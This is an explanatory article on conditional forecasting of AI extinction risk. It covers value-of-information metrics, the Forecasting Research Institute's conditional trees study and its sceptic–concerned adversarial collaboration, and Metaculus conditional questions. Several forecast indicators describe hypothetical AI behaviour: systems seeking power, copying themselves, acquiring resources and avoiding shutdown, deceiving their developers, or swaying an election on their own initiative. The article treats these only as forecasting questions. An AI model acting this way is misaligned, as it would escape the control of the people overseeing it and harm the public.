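Entropy is zero when the forecaster is certain and highest, at 1 bit, when her forecast is 50%. At 10%, her entropy is 0.469 bits. It would rise to 0.881 after a yes, because 30% is closer to even odds, and fall to 0.286 after a no. The average is 0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.286, or 0.405 bits. So she expects the answer to remove 0.469 − 0.405 = 0.064 bits of uncertainty, even though a yes would leave her less certain. On Metaculus' Baseline score, knowing the answer would improve her expected result on the ultimate question by 6.4 points.

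She would learn the most from the answer to the ultimate question itself, which would remove all 0.469 bits of her uncertainty. Dividing 0.064 by 0.469 gives about 14%, which the researchers call the percentage of maximum VOI. By this measure, automated AI research scores 30% for Anna and 0% for Ben.

The percentage makes it possible to compare people who start from very different forecasts. Someone who puts extinction at 0.25%, the superforecasters' average, has only 0.025 bits of uncertainty to remove, so every question would look almost worthless if measured in bits.

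A dramatic event scores low if it is very unlikely. Suppose the forecaster at 10% would jump to 90% after an event that has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The divergence for a yes is 2.54 bits, but multiplying it by the event's probability of 0.001 leaves only 0.0025 bits. If the event does not happen, her forecast barely changes, from 10% to 9.92%. The question scores about 0.5% of the maximum, compared with 14% for the less dramatic indicator.

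### Interview questions against popular ones

Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each question. They estimated the probability of the event and the probability of extinction if it happened, which let the researchers calculate the probability of extinction if it didn't happen. Five colleagues who knew the experts' views well also ranked the questions on the experts' behalf. The researchers used both sets of ratings to shorten the list, and the superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts, most of them pressed for time, each answered three or six randomly chosen questions.

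For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, which the researchers chose mainly for their number of participants. The table shows the top five from each source.

| Question | Source | Deadline | Percentage of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is inadequate | Interview | 2050 | 6.34% |
| Administrative disempowerment | Interview | 2030 | 3.55% |
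| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | Interview | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system that seeks power | Interview | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens are feasible and cheap | Interview | 2030 | 1.37% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved superintelligence alignment | Platform | 2027 | 0.28% |
| An AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test | Platform | 2030 | 0.27% |
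| Brain emulation is the first route to human-level digital intelligence | Platform | 2060 | 0.23% |
| A machine matches graduate students on an expert-designed exam | Platform | 2040 | 0.14% |
| The US limits computing capacity | Platform | 2050 | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions with deadlines up to 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average. A gap at least that large would appear about 2.5% of the time if there were no real difference (p = .025). For later deadlines, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but that result was not statistically significant (p = .10).

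McCaslin and colleagues point out that platforms don't look for informative questions. People forecast what interests them, such as whether an AI will make a full-length film or whether a language model will beat a top chess player. The superforecasters rated both questions at 0.00%. The comparison therefore shows that looking for informative questions can work, which is useful to know but not very surprising.

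It shows less about the interviews, because most of the 13 questions had passed a selection process. As a check, the researchers also took two at random from the bottom half of the ratings. Those two scored 0.26% and 0.02%, about the same as the platform questions. A typical question straight from an interview might therefore be much less than nine times as informative as a popular one.

The interview questions did differ in subject from those on the platforms. AI alignment and harm from AI each made up 20% of the topic labels for the interview set, compared with 12% for alignment and 7% for harm on the platforms. One of the researchers compared 31 alignment ideas from the interviews with the platforms' questions and found only two that an existing question fully or mostly captured.

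### One forecaster's opinion

Most of the score for administrative disempowerment came from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. This person's forecasts scored 25% of the maximum. The other seven averaged about 0.5% of the maximum, and three of them would not have changed their forecasts.

Very unlikely events usually score low, but one can be very informative to a sceptic who thinks that much of the danger depends on it. This forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if the event happened. Multiplying the two gives 0.05%, which is half of the forecaster's total extinction risk of 0.1%. If the event did not happen by 2030, the forecast of extinction would therefore fall by about half.

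Without this one answer, the average for the 2030 interview questions falls from about 1.2% to 0.8%, which is still more than six times the platform average. The ranking is much less reliable, because no difference between two questions' average scores was statistically significant, and the question about mass deaths also ranked first because of one strong opinion. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers, the question on shutting down a power-seeking system did better than any other with a later deadline.

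The researchers had ranked the superforecasters' one-minute answers by median, which one unusually high answer can hardly affect, and had eliminated the mass-deaths question at that stage. They brought it back for a later survey and ranked the final results by mean. They defend the mean by arguing that an outlier among eight people may represent a real minority in a larger population. That is a good reason to ask more people the question, but not to treat it as the most informative one.

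The top questions also depended heavily on whom the researchers happened to interview. The question on administrative disempowerment came first for 2030 among both the superforecasters and the experts. Among questions with later deadlines, the superforecasters' top one was about mass deaths, and the experts' was whether the world will still lack an aligned general AI in 2070. The codes in the published list show that all three questions came from the same interviewee.

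### What the quick filter may have missed

The one-minute forecasts were a poor guide to the longer ones. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the superforecasters' two sets of VOI ratings was only 0.03. In the quick round, every superforecaster who answered the question on deep learning revenue gave it a value of zero, but about two months later it ranked second among the 2030 questions. It was still in the set only because the experts' stand-ins had ranked it highly.

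For later deadlines, the overall correlation was 0.99. A few extreme answers probably raised that figure a lot, since the correlation for most individual questions was between 0.1 and 0.4.

The stand-ins did not predict the experts' views on the 2030 questions either. A question about AI systems making purchases by themselves, which the researchers had drawn at random from the bottom half, came second among the experts. The 60 or so questions that never reached the longer survey may well include better ones.

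### From single questions to a tree

Scores for single questions can't be added up, because the indicators overlap. If an AI system killed a million people, for example, its developers would probably also have tried to shut it down. To build a full tree, the researchers asked seven of the superforecasters about four leading questions, which covered administrative disempowerment, extinction-level pathogens, mass deaths and power-seeking. Each forecaster estimated the probability of each of the 16 combinations of yes and no answers, and the probability of extinction in each case. A spreadsheet showed them the overall forecast their answers implied.

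In the combined tree, the starting forecast of extinction was 0.94%. It rose to 6.2% if experts judged extinction-level pathogens feasible and AI also caused mass deaths, a combination with a 2.8% chance. If all four indicators happened, the forecast rose to about 10%, or 10.7 times the starting value. If none did, it fell to about 0.3%. Even after all four disasters or warnings, these forecasters' average forecast would have been lower than the 16.8% the experts already gave.

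The starting forecast was well above the 0.25% that the superforecasters had given in July 2023. Two of the seven had raised theirs substantially by early 2024, one from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers suggest that recent events or thinking through the scenarios could explain this. Thinking through the scenarios could have raised the forecasts through the unpacking effect, since the forecasters were judging extinction in 16 separate cases. If so, building a tree can change the forecast it is supposed to explain.

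### Expected updates and real ones

Worried experts suggested most of the questions, but sceptical superforecasters supplied the ratings behind the main comparison. The two groups sometimes valued questions differently. The question on the lack of an aligned general AI was worth 14.7% of the maximum to the experts but only 0.37% to the superforecasters. The superforecasters thought a yes would slightly lower the risk, perhaps because they took it to mean that nobody had built general AI. Worried raters might have produced a different gap between the interview and platform questions.

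VOI also measures only how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody knows how well they can predict this. Many of the superforecasters' first answers were mathematically inconsistent, because they implied a higher chance of the indicator and extinction both happening than of extinction happening at all, and the researchers had to ask for corrections. Even consistent answers might not predict what a forecaster does later, since someone who expects to triple their estimate after a warning shot may find reasons to dismiss the incident when it comes.

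The researchers suggest going back to the participants once the 2030 questions have resolved, to see whether their forecasts of extinction have changed as they expected. The institute has also tried conditional trees on baseball games, where the final question resolves quickly enough to test the method. Molly Hickman, who worked on the study, and Rajashree Agrawal argue in a later essay, *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, that conditional forecasts can make people's vague models of the world easier to understand. The trees can therefore be useful as a record of what each forecaster believes, even before anyone has tested them.

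At 20 minutes each, 13 questions take a forecaster more than four hours. Before that, the researchers had to interview experts, write the questions and collect a first round of ratings. Experts were happy to talk for an hour but much less willing to rate questions afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future, and suggest that language models or paid crowds could do some of the work.

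### Early signs since publication

In August 2024, the institute posted four of the indicators on Manifold and Metaculus, with conditional questions that link each one to extinction. Few people have taken part on Manifold, where *Conditional on the following events…* had only two traders by May 2026 and all its branches were still open. Its prices implied a 34% chance of extinction if administrative disempowerment happens by 2030 and an 8% chance if it does not. The chance of administrative disempowerment by 2030 was also priced at 34%, which makes the overall implied chance of extinction 17%.

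The market on power-seeking gave extinction a 45% chance if developers shut down a power-seeking system by 2050 and 13% if they do not. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down…* had put the chance of such a shutdown at 66% a year earlier. Together, these prices imply a 34% chance of extinction, twice the previous result. The two results should agree. The different dates may explain some of the gap, but with so few traders, there was also little to bring the prices into line.

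Another indicator, on deceptive AI, may already have happened if its wording is read literally. One of its three conditions is that a top laboratory publicly reports deceptive behaviour in one of its state-of-the-art systems, and laboratories now regularly describe such behaviour in the safety reports they publish with new models. The interviewee had in mind a more serious case, in which a deployed system does harm and an investigation finds that it wasn't a mistake. This question was not among the four the institute posted, so neither platform will resolve it. The superforecasters had said that a yes would, on average, roughly triple their estimates of the risk of extinction. A judge who counted the laboratories' reports as a yes could test that prediction well before 2030.

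## Using near-term questions to locate a disagreement about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more direct approach in April and May 2023, while the conditional trees study was still under way. It brought together people who were worried about AI risk and people who doubted it, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which each side has to describe the other's position fairly and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

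The project followed the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, where the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion had not materially changed either side's views. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worry, while others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

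### Eight weeks of discussion

The new project had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them.

The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million, or its output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Nobody could confirm that such a collapse had lasted that long, but the study needed the definition only as a target for conditional forecasts. Like the question in the conditional trees study, the definition excludes outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses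 power.

The sceptics read essays arguing for concern and, in three sessions, questioned AI risk experts. Everyone debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The forecasts hardly changed. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to news about how governments and the public were responding to AI risk. One of them went from 60% to 30%.

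The disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding. In a final survey, both groups listed the best arguments on each side, and their lists were similar. Both knew, for example, that the sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone and that the concerned group thought alignment was an unsolved technical problem. The researchers judged the similarity themselves, and someone can summarise an argument without understanding why others find it convincing. Still, after 80 hours it is hard to argue that the sceptics hadn't heard the case.

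### Measuring whether an answer would narrow the gap

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the researchers turned the most promising into questions, almost all with deadlines around 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 such questions and about an hour on each of four others. For every question, they gave the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was. The researchers used these to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

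Value of information, from the previous section, measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer to a question. The study's second metric, value of discrimination (VOD), measures how much closer the answer should bring two people's views. A question can score high on one metric and low on the other.

Suppose Maya puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and Tom puts it at 2%, a gap of 18 points. Both give some event a 50% chance. If it happens, each will add one point, moving to 21% and 3%. If it doesn't, each will subtract one, moving to 19% and 1%. Either way, Tom's estimate will have changed by half, which is a large update, but the gap will still be 18 points.

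Maya gives another event a 60% chance, and Tom gives it 5%. If it happens, her estimate of the risk will rise to 30% and his to 21%. If it doesn't, hers will fall to 5% and his to 1%. The gap between their estimates shrinks to 9 points in the first case and 4 in the second, so this question identifies something they really disagree about.

Averaging those two gaps requires a single probability for the event, which the study gets by taking the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Maya's odds are 1.5 and Tom's are 0.053, so the pooled odds are √(1.5 × 0.053) = 0.28, or a probability of 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 9 + 0.78 × 4, or about 5 points.

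Rosenberg and colleagues measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of percentage points, taking it in both directions:

D(p, q) = KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)

If r is the pooled probability of the event, and A and B are the two people, then

VOD = D(now) − [r × D(after a yes) + (1 − r) × D(after a no)]

where each D compares A's forecast of the ultimate question with B's. A positive VOD means that the two should end up closer together, and a negative one means that they should end up further apart. Dividing by D(now) gives the share of the disagreement that the answer should remove. Maya and Tom's second question would remove 86% of theirs. The first scores about −6%, because on this scale Tom's fall from 2% to 1% counts for more than a rise from 2% to 3%.

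### The question that would narrow it most

No question in the study came close to removing 86% of the disagreement. The best one was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Across the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, it would remove about 5% of the median pair's disagreement. It was also the most useful question for 49 of those pairs, counting both a ten-minute and a one-hour version.

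The median pair were two participants with the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, starting forecast | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The pooled chance of a yes is 22%, which makes the expected gap 21.7 points, about one point less than at the start. Blake's estimate would barely change either way. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from the more likely case, in which evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes less worried. If they do find these abilities, the gap will widen.

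Even that one-point drop appears only because the calculation uses a pooled probability of a yes, which is a compromise between Yael's and Blake's, and Blake thinks a yes is less likely. By Yael's own probabilities, the average forecast after the answer is 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4%, which is still 22.9%. It has to be, because anyone who expected to end up lower on average should already have lowered the forecast.

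Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. If evaluators found these abilities, the sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance. The researchers also recalculated the sceptics' value of information using the concerned group's probabilities for each event. This raised the median for this question about 120-fold and moved the question from eighth place to second. If the concerned group is right about what evaluators will find, many sceptics will change their forecasts more than they expect.

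### Why the two groups' best questions differed

The table shows some of the questions with the highest value of information for each group. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be consistent with each other the way one person's answers would be.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: catastrophe after yes / no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: catastrophe after yes / no |
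|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Most informative for sceptics** | | | | |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| An AI system, on its own initiative, sways a democratic election | 2% | 20% / 21% | 0.3% | 1% / 0.1% |
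| **Most informative for the concerned** | | | | |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

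The sceptics doubted that AI could kill everyone, or would try to, so they looked for evidence of lethal technology or of an AI system actually seizing influence. The concerned group already found the theory convincing, and much of their uncertainty was about whether researchers would solve alignment. Both groups gave a 5% chance of a theoretical solution to alignment, which would nearly remove the concerned group's worry but would not change the median sceptic's view of the risk.

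Among the questions due by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Participants seem to have reasoned that if people they trust had changed their minds by 2030, there would be good evidence for it. They did not trust the other side in the same way. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question on alignment researchers would not update at all, and one explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The question would therefore widen the disagreement by about 10% for the median pair. The concerned participant in that pair would probably see the researchers hold firm and become more worried, while the sceptic's view stayed the same.

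Questions on some popular topics scored zero for the median member of each group. They included whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release. A question on whether AI would write review articles and popular apps by itself, similar to one from the conditional trees study, also scored zero. Sometimes the wording of a question caused the low score. Both groups cared whether AI systems would tend to seek power whatever their goals, but a question on whether there would be four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this scored zero, and one participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce.

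Each group had only 11 people, so few of the rankings would probably hold with different participants. The quick answers were also unstable. One question asked about two AI disasters, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe following such events was 37%. After an hour, it was 17%, which was below their starting forecast. They may have thought harder about how governments would react, but since the extra time reversed the direction of their update, the method needs more than ten minutes per question.

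The participants also did not always update as they had predicted. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to barely change their forecasts, but a few lowered their forecasts substantially within weeks because politicians had begun to pay attention.

### A disagreement about the longer run

The sceptics' low starting forecast limits how far they can expect any question due by 2030 to raise it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising that forecast to 1% or higher, since that alone would put the average of their possible later forecasts above 0.1%. The concerned group had more room to move, but 2030 is still 70 years before the question about catastrophe itself closes.

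A survey of longer-term outcomes showed more agreement. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The survey also asked when, if ever, AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| First bad outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
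|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The totals of 40% and 30% are far closer than 20% and 0.12%, but the concerned group expects most of the danger this century, while the sceptics spread theirs over the next thousand years. Anna and Ben's forecasts raised the same problem, though they differed over routes rather than timing. The individual figures deserve little weight, because nobody has a track record of forecasting this far ahead. Still, they suggest that many of the sceptics doubted the timing and severity of the harm more than AI's potential to be dangerous. Several considered even a 1% risk alarmingly high.

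The groups also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Sceptics argued that robots would lag behind software and that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would be developed by 2100 but not widely used, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

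Part of that gap may come from the wording. In a comment on the researchers' online summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt asked whether the question covered people who defer to trustworthy AI advisers or gradually become AIs themselves. He also objected to the focus on extinction, which he thought perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. His probabilities were otherwise similar to the concerned group's.

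Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to differences in general outlook. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned group from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Sceptics thought humanity would die out only if many things went wrong, while the concerned group thought many things would have to go right for it to survive. Soares and Carlsmith had disagreed in the same way about how to set up a chain of premises. Rosenberg and colleagues base this explanation on reading the discussions and did not measure outlook, but it fits the forecasts. None of the 37 questions about AI closed more than a twentieth of the gap, and at least one should have if the groups differed only over facts of that kind.

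### Do people need different questions?

The list may also have missed the real difference. In *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, Hickman and Agrawal argue that people who disagree often think in different basic concepts, or "primitives." Two questions may both be essential to Bernice because she sees a government's competence in one crisis as separate from its competence in another. Arjun thinks in terms of general institutional competence, so he can largely infer the answer to one question from the answer to the other.

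A shared list of questions can hide a difference in how much the answers overlap for each person. Suppose either answer alone would shift the views of Arjun and Bernice by the same amount, so that both of them give the two questions identical scores. After the first answer, Arjun would learn almost nothing from the second, while Bernice would learn as much from the second as she did from the first. To see this difference, a researcher would have to ask about combinations of answers, which the adversarial collaboration did not do.

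The study offers some support for the argument, because participants could agree that an event was important and draw opposite conclusions from it. One of the one-hour questions, the only one with a deadline after 2030, was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. It had the highest value of information for the concerned group, who gave it a median chance of 43%, compared with the sceptics' 2%. Across both groups, ten people would raise their forecasts of catastrophe if it happened, eight would lower them and four would not change them. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close. The question can't separate these two views, because people with either view could answer yes.

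Concerned participants also disagreed about what the evaluators' finding would mean. Some would be more worried because AI had advanced so quickly, and others less worried because the tests had caught the danger in time. The group's median forecast after a yes was 25%, the same as its starting forecast, but this figure combines two different views of what would happen next. People may also imagine different events when they read the same question. Someone who fears AI may picture a system that resists a government's attempts to turn it off, while a sceptic may picture a laboratory test that only technically meets the question's wording.

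Hickman and Agrawal suggest that each person build a tree from their own concepts and then forecast on the other person's. The pair could then see whether they disagree about an event's probability, its importance or its connection with other events. That seems a better way to understand a particular disagreement, but it makes comparison harder. With 22 separate trees, the researchers could not have ranked questions across 121 pairs, and each participant would have had 11 opposing trees to work through. Hickman and Agrawal also don't establish whether exchanging trees would bring anyone closer together. In this study, participants from both sides helped write the shared list, but it did little to reduce their disagreement.

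### What had happened by late 2026

Most of the questions run until 2030, but there is already some evidence on one of them, whether an AI system would be more accurate than the median of ten superforecasters on 100 questions. The sceptics gave this a 19% chance and the concerned group 33%. Earlier in 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put the best humans still narrowly ahead and predicted parity in about six months. AI systems then took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson found a statistical tie between teams of ten professional forecasters and ten bots. None of these comparisons exactly matches the one in the question, but a yes by 2030 now looks much more likely than either group thought. A yes would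 do little to settle the argument about risk, since the concerned group's median forecast would be 26% after a yes and 21% after a no.

The tournament that preceded the study has produced firmer results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the 169 participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate across all subjects, but both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored much higher than the forecasters expected on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical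 Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

All 11 sceptics had taken part in that tournament, so these errors are a reason to trust their slower timelines less, including the date of 2450. The errors are weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe, because both groups already expected very capable AI this century and most of the capability questions had little bearing on their forecasts of disaster. A sceptic could accept that AI has advanced faster than expected and still doubt that it would try to kill everyone, or that it would succeed.

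The evaluators' question bears more directly on that doubt, but it may be difficult to resolve. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong pointed out that one version of evading shutdown would be much harder than the other conditions. A frontier model that needs specialised hardware would have to do work that normally requires a team of engineers. The question could resolve yes at any time, but it can't resolve no, the answer that would do most to narrow the disagreement between the two groups, before the end of 2030.

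## Conditional questions on a public platform: Metaculus

Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, has offered conditional questions since February 2023. Anyone can enter a forecast in a minute, participation is voluntary, and a question can stay open for decades. Most participants in the adversarial collaboration, by contrast, spent dozens of hours on it.

### One condition and two forecasts

A conditional pair joins two yes-or-no questions already on the site. Metaculus calls the condition the parent and the target question the child. The forecaster gives two probabilities for the child, one if the parent resolves yes and one if it resolves no.

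In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), the parent question was whether Microsoft's Bing would have more than 5% of the search market in March 2024. The child question was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion. Forecasters gave Alphabet's fall a 56% chance if Bing exceeded 5% and a 44% chance if it did not.

Once the parent question resolves, Metaculus automatically annuls the forecast for the case that did not occur. The other forecast stays open until the child question resolves, and then counts like an ordinary forecast. For example, if Bing missed 5%, there would be no way to check whether 56% was a good forecast.

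Annulment gives forecasters no reason to misreport. The score counts only if the condition is met, so the best forecast is still the probability they think would be right in that case. But annulment weakens the reward for effort. If an hour's research would improve a forecaster's expected score by 10 points on an ordinary question, it would improve it by only half a point on a branch with a 5% chance of being scored.

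A pair of conditional questions can record the kind of difference that separated Anna and Ben, but Metaculus' public display may hide it. The headline figure is a median, and the histograms that Metaculus added in March 2023 show the two branches separately. Anna forecast 70% on one branch and 10% on the other, while Ben forecast 40% on both. If one person had instead forecast 70% and 40%, and another 40% and 10%, the histograms would be the same. Yet each of those two people would update by 30 points, whereas Anna would update by 60 and Ben not at all.

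Pairs with early deadlines can at least give forecasters feedback. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), a tournament of conditional pairs, ran from October 2023 to December 2024. Pairs about the long-term risks of AI take much longer to resolve.

### A tree that stays open until 2100

The four high-scoring indicators that McCaslin and colleagues' institute posted in August 2024 belong to a Metaculus series called "Conditional Trees: AI Risk". The series also contains the study's ultimate question and a conditional pair for each indicator, and is due to end in July 2100.

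It has attracted far fewer people than the platform's popular endpoint questions. The ultimate question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall* (lbiii, 2024), had 76 forecasters in October 2025. A month later, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), which covers extinction from any cause, had about 1,700.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
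| **Popular endpoint questions** | | | |
| First general AI system | November 2030 | 1,900 | Second half of 2026 |
| First "weakly general" AI system | September 2027 | 1,800 | Second half of 2026 |
| Human extinction before 2100, any cause | 1% | 1,700 | November 2025 |
| **Conditional Trees series** | | | |
| AI reduces the population to below 5,000 by 2100 | 2% | 76 | October 2025 |
| The response is insufficient, if AI kills over a million people by 2050 | 80% | 34 | October 2025 |
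| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years to 2030 | 40% | 29 | September 2025 |
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 7.9% | 16 | January 2025 |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI system by 2050 | 70% | 12 | October 2024 |

The indicator forecasts are unstable because so few people made them. The forecast for Metaculus' *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double* (2024) moved by 20 percentage points in a week. Metaculus forecasters gave administrative disempowerment a 7.9% chance, which is about half the superforecasters' average in the original study and less than a quarter of Manifold's later market price.

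The conditional wording alone doesn't explain the low numbers of forecasters. In June 2026, Metaculus listed an older question on whether AI would cause a global catastrophe, if one occurs, with 468 forecasters. Another, on whether an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people, had 329. Each of these makes sense by itself and takes one number to answer, whereas a pair takes two numbers and requires forecasters to understand both of the questions it links.

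One of the indicators also differs from its version in the study, where a yes required both mass deaths and an inadequate response. Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) takes the deaths as given, so forecasters predict only the response. The forecast rose from 69% in February 2025 to 80% in October, but this doesn't show that forecasters thought the deaths had become more likely.

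Metaculus also doesn't require forecasts on related questions to agree. The table puts extinction from any cause at 1% and near-extinction from AI at 2%, though the first should be about as likely as the second, or more likely. Both forecasts could be right only if an AI that killed nearly everyone would often leave a few survivors. The difference is small and may be partly due to rounding, but different people answered the two questions and didn't have to reconcile their forecasts.

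The post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* found a larger gap. At the time, the Metaculus forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.3%, while a series on global catastrophes implied a 12% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%. The two forecasts are consistent only if no more than about one in 40 such collapses led to extinction by 2100. On a later Metaculus question, 44 forecasters put the chance of extinction within 20 years of a collapse of that size at 22%.

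The same reasoning limits what forecasters can consistently enter in the pairs. If the ultimate question is at 2% and administrative disempowerment is at 7.9%, extinction can't be more than 25% likely given disempowerment, since 0.079 × 0.25 accounts for the whole 2%. Given a doubling of deep learning revenue every two years, extinction can't be more than 5% likely. Metaculus' question *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* has a 70% forecast, so extinction can't be more than 2.9% likely given a shutdown. An indicator that forecasters already expect therefore can't raise their estimate much if they put the final risk at 2%.

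### Starting the clock when general AI arrives

A different series, Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), uses one condition for nearly all its questions. It began in July 2024 as a week-long effort to think about the world after general AI, and has about 30 questions on subjects such as employment, poverty, economic growth and population. Each question is about the world five years after general AI arrives, rather than on a calendar date.

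Conditional questions separate the effects of general AI from its timing. Suppose two people both forecast that 50% of the US population will have jobs in 2035, compared with about 60% in recent years. One thinks general AI has an even chance of arriving by 2030 and would reduce employment to 40%. The other is sure it will arrive by 2030 and expects it to reduce employment to 50%. If asked about employment five years after general AI arrives, the first would forecast 40% and the second 50%.

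Forecasts in the series also don't have to change whenever the expected date of general AI does. The median date was February 2033 in June 2026 and November 2030 in the later listing in the table. After a shift like that, a forecast of employment in 2035 would need revising, but a forecast for five years after general AI would need revising only if an earlier arrival would also change the effects, for example because governments had less time to prepare.

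In that later listing, the Metaculus median for the US employment ratio was 39.7%, with half the probability between 17.7% and 55.6%. The median for annual world growth was 7.4%. Five years at that rate would make the world economy about 43% larger. Forecasters expected far fewer Americans to work, but they also expected growth far below the yearly doubling of output predicted in some accounts of general AI. Only 28 people had answered the employment question and 35 the growth question.

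The answers are hard to interpret if the starting event is unclear. The main Metaculus question on general AI requires a single system that can, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the judges can send text, images and audio. Under a definition like this, the five-year period might start years after AI had begun to replace workers, because nobody had run the test. Much of the fall in employment would then come before the period began.

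The forecasts show how much the definition matters. The medians for "weakly general" and general AI are more than three years apart. A third question asks how long after weakly general AI superintelligence will arrive, and the median is 28 months. Counted from September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people had answered the third question. Even so, many forecasters seem to have had different machines in mind when they answered questions with almost the same name.

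Unless otherwise specified, the series also assumes that general AI has not caused human extinction, so the growth forecast applies only to futures in which people survive. Someone who expects either great wealth or extinction could therefore forecast very high growth even while thinking extinction is likely.

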